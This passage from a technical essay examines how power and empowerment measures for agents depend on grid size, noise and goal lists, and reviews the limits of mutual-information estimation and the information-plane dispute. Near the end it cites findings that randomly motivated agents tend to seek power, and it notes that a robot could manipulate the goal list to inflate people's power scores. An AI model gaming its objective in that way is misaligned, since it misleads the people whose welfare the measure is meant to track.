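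They recommend a more systematic version of the sample-size check. For each γ from 1 to 10, the modeller divides the data into γ equal parts and averages the estimates from the parts. If the averages lie close to a straight line when plotted against γ, extending the line to γ = 0 gives an estimate for unlimited data. If they don't, the modeller should report that the estimation failed. In the storm, with cells 1 millimetre wide, the averages for one, two and three parts would be about 13.3, 12.3 and 11.7 bits. These do not lie on a straight line, so the check would reveal the error.

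With this procedure, Abdelaleem and colleagues recovered a true value of 4 bits from only 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, which was possible because just ten hidden variables carried the relationship. Their rough rule for data without such structure is that the number of samples must be much larger than (L/a)^K, where L is the range of each variable, a is the size of the smallest feature in the joint distribution and K is the total number of variables. With noise of width 0.1 metres, that threshold is a million for the line state, which has one action variable and one outcome variable, and 10,000 for the square state, which has two of each. A sample that is large enough for the square state may therefore be far too small for the line state.

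### How much a sample can guarantee

Instead of estimating the mutual information accurately, a modeller can look for a lower bound that the true value almost certainly exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such a bound cannot be large.

Their theorem covers any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number B that is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution of the data. If N is at least 50, then for every distribution, with probability at least 0.96,

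B ≤ 2 ln N + 5.

The bound is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. For 10,000 samples, the bound is 23.4 nats, or 33.8 bits. That is higher than any score in the table above, so the theorem does not rule out guarantees for those scores. But a guarantee of 100 bits would require more than 90 trillion samples, and each further bit would require about 1.4 times as many. No finite sample can guarantee that mutual information is infinite.

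The proof replaces the true distribution of a discrete variable with a substitute. The substitute keeps the probabilities of the kN² most probable values, for some constant k, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. It has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). Every value whose probability changes is so rare that N samples are unlikely to contain it twice, under either distribution. A procedure based on how often values repeat therefore cannot distinguish the two distributions, and any lower bound that is valid for the substitute must also be low for the original. Since mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the same limit applies to it. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the supremum over all ways of dividing them into cells.

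The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Someone who knows that gusts spread the marker evenly over 0.1 metres can calculate the capacity of the line state without samples. McAllester and Stratos also suggest estimating the two entropies in H(S) − H(S|A) separately and subtracting. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, but in their synthetic tests this method did better than methods that maximise a lower bound.

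### The dispute over information planes

In one well-documented case, neural network researchers mistook a grid-dependent score for the real quantity. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units that output numbers. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained a small network to sort 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. They divided each unit's output range into 30 bins and estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct class. A plot of one quantity against the other is called an information plane.

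During training, information about the class rose quickly, then information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this decline "compression" and proposed that networks do well on new data because they discard irrelevant detail.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with a different type of unit, ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. Using 100 bins, they found no compression. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), the original researchers replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) then analysed a single ReLU network in two ways. It found no compression in the hidden layers when it assumed the same amount of noise in every layer, but found compression in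 two of them when it scaled the noise to each layer's activity.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) pointed out that the true information a layer carries about the input could not have fallen. The networks were deterministic, so if the input is continuous, this information is infinite, as in other noiseless systems. If the input is one of 4,096 strings, each string almost always produces a different pattern of outputs, so the information stays at log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves for the original network flattened out at 12 bits. In a larger network that classified images of handwritten digits, even two bins per unit gave about 13.29 bits in every layer throughout training, which is log₂ of the number of test images, 10,000.

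Adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit of a network makes the mutual information finite, which made it possible to test what the binned score had been measuring. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance; in the digit task, the average number of errors was 50 without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1. In the noisy version of the original network, information about the input fell when the outputs for inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. The binned score followed the same trend, so it had been tracking clustering. Constraining the network's weights removed both the clusters and the fall in information, and accuracy on new data rose from 97 to 98 per cent.

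Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that information planes made with different estimators are not comparable. One of the review's illustrations shows how the score for the same 512 data points, grouped in four well-separated clusters, changes with the bins. The score is close to 0 bits if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits if each point has its own bin.

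Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for bins by training networks whose units could take at most 256 values. On the original task, they could then calculate the information exactly, because the 4,096 strings are all the possible inputs. The output layer showed compression with both types of unit. Among the hidden layers, only the last showed it, and only with the original type of unit. Both camps were therefore partly right about compression, although neither had measured the information properly.

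For images, a data set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the sample-size ceiling applies again. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and that a reliable estimate would require about 10³⁵ samples. They instead trained 375 networks with on-off units and measured only layers narrow enough for their data, except for two layers that they flag. Most of the networks showed clear compression. The rank correlation between accuracy and information about the input ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, so more compressed networks did better in some designs and worse in others. This is better evidence than the early plots, although it comes only from small networks and their narrowest layers.

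### What to report with a power score

Binned scores can still be useful, since the clustering of a network and the number of 10-centimetre cells a robot can reach are both real properties. But readers need to know which quantity a score measures. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, requires researchers to state any division of continuous variables into bins and to evaluate it as a separate choice. A report of a power score should state the cell size, the noise model, the set of actions, the sample size and the slope at the finest grids tested.

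The noise model should separate system noise, sensor noise and any noise the modeller added. The description of the actions should include their number and spacing. If the modeller used samples, the report should also include how the score changed when the number of samples doubled.

Some methods tie the grid to the sample size. The maximal information coefficient, a measure of how strongly two variables are related, limits the number of cells to n^0.6, where n is the number of samples, according to *A New Algorithm to Optimize Maximal Information Coefficient*. With 10,000 samples, that allows about 250 cells, enough for 15 bins for the action and 15 for the outcome. On the 100-metre line, each bin would be nearly 7 metres wide. This cap avoids most of the spurious information, but it also rules out the fine grids needed to see a continuum limit.

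The table gives sample reports for two scores from the running example.

| Item | Line state with noise | Square state without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.97 bits | 13.28 bits |
| Cell size | 1 millimetre | 1 millimetre |
| Noise model | Uniform, 0.1 metres wide, along the line | None |
| Action set | 1,000 targets, 0.1 metres apart | Any point, chosen evenly |
| Sample size | None (calculated from the noise model) | 10,000 |
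| Slope from 2 millimetres to 1 | 0 bits per halving | 0.03 bits per halving |
| Score with twice the samples | Not applicable | 14.27 bits |

The square's score is almost exactly log₂ 10,000 and rises by nearly 1 bit when the sample doubles, so it reflects the number of samples more than the agent. The first row alone doesn't show this, because both slopes look flat and the square seems to have a finite score 3.31 bits above the line's.

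## Whether a power measure should be required to have a continuum limit

Cell counts have no continuum limit, whereas capacity has one if there is enough noise. This may seem a good reason to reject the count as a measure of power. The argument would run as follows:

1. The modeller chooses the grid.
2. A measure of power should not depend on the modeller's choices.
3. A measure that gives a new score with every refinement of the grid is therefore defective.

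A measure with a continuum limit passes this test because all fine enough grids give almost the same score. But both premises have exceptions. Some measures also pass the test while giving high scores to states where an agent can do nothing useful.

### Grids that belong to the agent

Sometimes the agent's body determines the grid. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actuators to its sensors. If a robot's sensor reports positions to the nearest 10 centimetres, a 10-centimetre grid describes that robot correctly, and a finer grid would describe a robot with a better sensor. The modeller then has no reason to refine the grid, so it doesn't matter whether the score would converge.

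Physics also limits resolution, but often at a scale too small to change the ranking. At room temperature, heat typically displaces an object on a spring of stiffness 1 newton per metre by about 0.06 nanometres, whatever the object's mass. If this were the only noise, capacity would have a continuum limit, but the 1-metre square would still outrank a line from the Earth to the Moon, because the line ranks higher only when the noise is wider than 2.6 nanometres. In practice, wind, worn gears or an unsteady hand usually cause far more noise than heat does, and the amount differs between agents.

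Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose a convention for such cases. They want to compare how many bits of control different machines get per joule, which requires a finite number of bits. They define ε-empowerment as the capacity from an agent's actions to its later observation, with the observation rounded to a stated resolution ε. Researchers may state a noise model instead, but in either case they must report their choice and use it for every system in a comparison. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the resulting numbers are relative to a benchmark and not universal.

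This makes scores finite and reproducible, but someone still has to choose ε. Suppose there is no noise, and the sensor resolution is 10 centimetres for the agent in the line state and 1 millimetre for the agent in the square state. The table shows the two agents' scores under three rules.

| Resolution used | Line state (bits) | Square state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 9.97 | 19.93 |
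| 10 centimetres for both | 9.97 | 6.64 |
| 1 millimetre for both | 16.61 | 19.93 |

The 10-centimetre rule leaves out distinctions that the second agent can perceive, and the 1-millimetre rule counts distinctions that the first agent cannot perceive. If each agent is scored at its own sensor's resolution, swapping the sensors reverses the ranking. The line then scores 16.61 bits and the square 6.64, although neither agent can reach anything new.

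A common resolution may not exist. Salge and colleagues call empowerment universal because it gives comparable values for very different agents and situations. Their examples, which come from Klyubin and colleagues, include money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. No single ε applies to both pennies and sugar, so each case needs its own resolution. Someone with £100 in a bank account who spends in whole pennies can leave any of 10,001 balances, which gives an empowerment of 13.29 bits. If the bank started recording hundredths of a penny, the score would rise to 19.93 bits, but the customer could buy hardly anything new.

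An agent's own resolution can also change. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin and colleagues evolved an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment, and had to penalise each sensor slightly to avoid degenerate solutions. A finer sensor never lowers empowerment, so without such a penalty there is no natural point to stop refining it.

### Which choices a measure may depend on

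The second premise is too strong. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame someone has to choose. The frame includes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, a set of variables for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, a test for whether it pursues a goal, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. In some cases, a system counts as an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. If this is right, no measure of an agent's power can be independent of all the modeller's choices.

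Some of these choices determine the question. What a prisoner can do within an hour and what the prisoner can do within ten years are questions that should have different answers, so it is not a defect for a measure to depend on the horizon. Other choices affect only how accurately the modeller answers a question. A weather forecaster divides the atmosphere into cells because a computer cannot handle a continuum, and would be right to distrust a forecast that kept changing as the cells shrank.

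Whether a power measure should be required to have a continuum limit depends on why the cell size was chosen. If a warehouse manager wants to know how many separate 10-centimetre boxes a robot can reach, the manager needs only the 10-centimetre count, and its behaviour on finer grids is irrelevant. If the modeller uses 10-centimetre cells only to save computing time and presents the score as a fact about the continuous system, it is fair to require a limit.

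Power can be compared without a grid. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does so using lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. In its simplest definition, one situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. The paper shows that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose an action that makes a strictly larger set of lotteries available.

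By this definition, a robot arm without noise loses power when its elbow locks, because its hand can then reach only a circle within the ring it could reach before. Adding a track to the square increases power, although it adds no area. But the definition does not measure how much power the agent has gained or lost, and it cannot rank two situations if each offers something the other lacks, as the line and the square do. To rank them, a modeller has to add something to the definition, such as a cell size, a noise width, a reference measure or a set of goals.

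### Stable rankings without finite scores

A score can grow without bound as the grid is refined and still rank states consistently. For example, the cell counts of a 100-metre line and a 50-metre line both grow without bound, but the longer line always has more cells. An agent that just wants to move to the best available state needs only a ranking. Daubt and Redder rely on this when they drop the noise term from capacity.

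Other uses need the numbers themselves. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* requires a measure whose values can be subtracted to give a loss of power. When an agent's line shrinks from 100 metres to 50, the loss in log count is about 1 bit on every fine grid. When an agent that could reach the whole square becomes confined to one edge, the loss is 6.64 bits with 1-centimetre cells and 9.97 bits with 1-millimetre cells, and it grows without limit as the cells shrink.

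The numbers also matter when someone combines the power of several people. Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should use the total

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I),

where the sum runs over the people affected, I is each person's individual power and ξ is a positive parameter. The formula is averse to inequality. An extra bit of power raises P most if it goes to the person who has least.

Suppose one person is in the line state and another is in the square state. If there is no noise and every cell is a goal, each person's power is the logarithm of the cell count. With 10-centimetre cells, the person in the square state has less power, and if ξ = 1, a small gain for that person counts ten times as much as an equal gain for the other. With 1-millimetre cells, the person in the line state has less power, and the weights are exactly reversed. An AI system that could help only one of them would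 therefore choose differently depending on the grid. The choice is the same on all grids finer than 1 centimetre, but that does not justify it if the coarser grid was the sensible one.

### What an extra dimension is worth

Ranking states by dimension before size, as the count does on fine grids, has some merit. A second independent control multiplies an agent's options, because the agent can combine each setting of the first control with each setting of the second. Some limitations also concern only dimension. For example, the two masses joined by a spring can never move their common centre, and a stronger spring or a longer range of movement would not change that.

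Salge and colleagues distinguish empowerment, which can take any non-negative value, from controllability in control theory, which is the number of dimensions an agent can influence. This difference disappears without noise, because on a fine enough grid empowerment also ranks states by dimension, with size as a tie-breaker.

The objection to ranking by dimension first is that greater size can then never make up for a lower dimension. Compare a prisoner who can stand anywhere in a cell of 2 by 3 metres with a traveller who can stop anywhere along 1,000 kilometres of railway. On a 1-metre grid, the prisoner has 6 options and the traveller has a million. Once the grid spacing falls below 6 micrometres, the prisoner has more options than the traveller, but hardly anyone would conclude that the prisoner has more power.

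At a fixed resolution, an extra dimension adds a finite amount of power. Heitzig and Potham require individual power to be additive, so a person's power across two independent situations is the sum of their power in each. A new control that has k distinguishable settings and works independently of the others therefore adds log₂ k bits, as much as making an existing line k times longer. With noise of width 0.1 metres, the square's second coordinate has 10 distinguishable settings and adds 3.32 bits. With the same noise, 1 millimetre of sideways play has only one distinguishable setting and adds 0 bits.

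Refining a noiseless grid raises k, and therefore the value of the extra dimension, without limit. A second dimension can be a large gain, and the count reflects this. But on very fine grids the count wrongly ranks every gain of a dimension above any possible gain in size, even if nobody could notice or use the difference.

### High scores for useless control

Even if the second premise were true and every score had a limit, the limit might measure the wrong thing. Ji and colleagues prove this for empowerment with the same construction they use to make it infinite. Each of K skills leads to its own target state, and an observer sees the target with probability γ and the starting state otherwise. The mutual information is γ log K even if all the targets lie within an arbitrarily small distance δ of one central point.

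Suppose the agent's reward is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γδ. Both skills give the starting state's reward with probability 1 − γ, so they differ only in the rewards of their targets, which count with probability γ. Any two targets are at most 2δ apart, so their rewards differ by at most 2δ.

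For example, suppose γ = 0.9, K = 1,048,576 and the targets form a square lattice in a disc with a radius of 1 millimetre. The mutual information is then 18 bits, while the line state with noise of width 0.1 metres has a capacity of 9.97 bits. But if distances are in metres, the choice of skill changes the expected reward by at most 0.0018.

The score of 18 bits is a continuum limit. The targets are about 1.7 micrometres apart, so on a grid of 1-micrometre cells aligned with the lattice, each target has its own cell and further refinement does not change the score. On a 1-centimetre grid, the disc can fit into a single cell, which gives a score of zero. The coarse grid is still a better choice than the limit for anyone who cares only about differences of a centimetre or more. If Ji and colleagues' agent has a continuum of skills instead, the mutual information is infinite, but the bound of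 2γδ still holds.

The bound depends on how steeply the reward varies. A watchmaker may gain or lose a great deal by moving a part a tenth of a millimetre. If the reward can change by 1 per millimetre, the bound in the example rises from 0.0018 to 1.8, and the skills may be valuable. The theorem shows only that we cannot use mutual information to determine whether fine control has any value.

Coarse control can also be useless. In a discrete world, Ji and colleagues construct rewards that vary only in ways the agent's skills cannot affect. The mutual information is again γ log K, for K as large as we like, but every skill has the same expected reward.

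Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more concrete example, also without a continuum. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot that doesn't know the goal can either let the person operate a board of seven switches while blocking all four goals, or freeze the switches and let the person move straight to any goal.

With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the assistant, the person can attain one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the board, which makes every goal unattainable, even though the assistant would make any of them certain.

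Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, which raises both scores, but the board would still score higher than the assistant if they counted only final states. The person can flip up to three of the seven switches, which leaves the board in any of 64 patterns, or 6 bits. With the assistant, the person can end at any of four goals or in the starting state, or 2.32 bits. A longer horizon widens the gap. With ten steps, counting histories would give the board 30 bits and the assistant 5.36.

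This example is deliberately extreme, but irrelevant details are common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Including more of the particles in a model is like adding switches to the board or dividing a grid into more cells.

### Letting goals or distances set the resolution

A natural response is to count only differences that matter to somebody, as individual power does through its list of goals. The person can attain all four goals with the assistant, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and none with the board. In the disc example, a million skills give the agent no more power than one if no goal distinguishes between points a couple of millimetres apart.

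A modeller could instead choose a metric, a rule for how far apart outcomes are, and treat outcomes that are close enough as the same. But choosing a metric is an indirect way of saying what people care about. Ji and colleagues discuss temporal distance, which reflects how readily an agent gets from one state to another and remains well defined in continuous systems. The targets in the disc are less than 2 millimetres apart in space, but the agent can never leave a target once it has arrived, so the temporal distance between any two of them is infinite. A modeller who used temporal distance would therefore keep all million outcomes separate. Distance in space gives the sensible answer here only because we assumed that the reward changes slowly in space.

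Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that the list of goals include every state in at least one goal. A single goal containing every state meets this condition and gives everyone a score of 0 bits. A separate goal for each cell also meets it, and without noise this brings back the cell count, which grows as the grid is refined. Someone therefore has to choose the list of goals, because the axioms allow both extremes.

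Requiring a continuum limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second person uses the switchboard and cares only about its pattern, so each of the 128 patterns is a goal. The table gives undiscounted individual power for different lists of goals.

| Goals on the list | Switchboard | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The four original goals | None attainable | 2 bits |
| The 128 patterns | 6 bits | 0 bits |
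| All 132 goals | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

Combining the lists narrows the switchboard's lead from 6 bits to 3.68. The switchboard still leads because the attainable patterns far outnumber the four original goals. The formula gives every goal equal weight, so people who make finer distinctions have more influence on the score.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of goals from large language models' general knowledge of human goals, which would require mostly statistical data and none about particular individuals. This would exclude most goals that nobody holds, such as placing a dust particle at a particular spot, but it could also exclude goals that only a few people hold. If the list came from ordinary household tasks, the measure would show no loss of power for a watchmaker whose hands began to tremble by half a millimetre.

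*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* avoids the list by assuming that the person has one utility function. It measures disempowerment as the gap between the utility the person could have attained at the start and the utility that actually results. It rules out distributions over reward functions because critics have called them the weak point of theorems about power-seeking. A single continuous utility function also makes a continuum limit easy to obtain.

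This approach also has drawbacks. It requires knowing the person's utility function, and Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals because those goals change and are hard to identify. A measure based on one utility function also does not fall when a person loses an option they do not currently want, such as the chance to leave a job they enjoy. Many people would regard that as a loss of power.

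The objection to assuming a distribution over rewards still partly applies when all goals are weighted equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that individual power equals the logarithm of the number of goals plus the logarithm of a probability of success, calculated as if every goal were equally likely, although they say that it involves no belief about which goal a person holds. Someone who rejects distributions over rewards could reasonably reject a uniform distribution over goals too.

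The choice of goals is even riskier if an AI system can influence it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising people's individual power could manipulate the list of goals. If it could add easy goals, or split an attainable goal into many versions, it would raise everyone's score without enabling anyone to do anything new. Refining a grid has the same effect on a cell count, but the modeller who refines it usually has no stake in the result.
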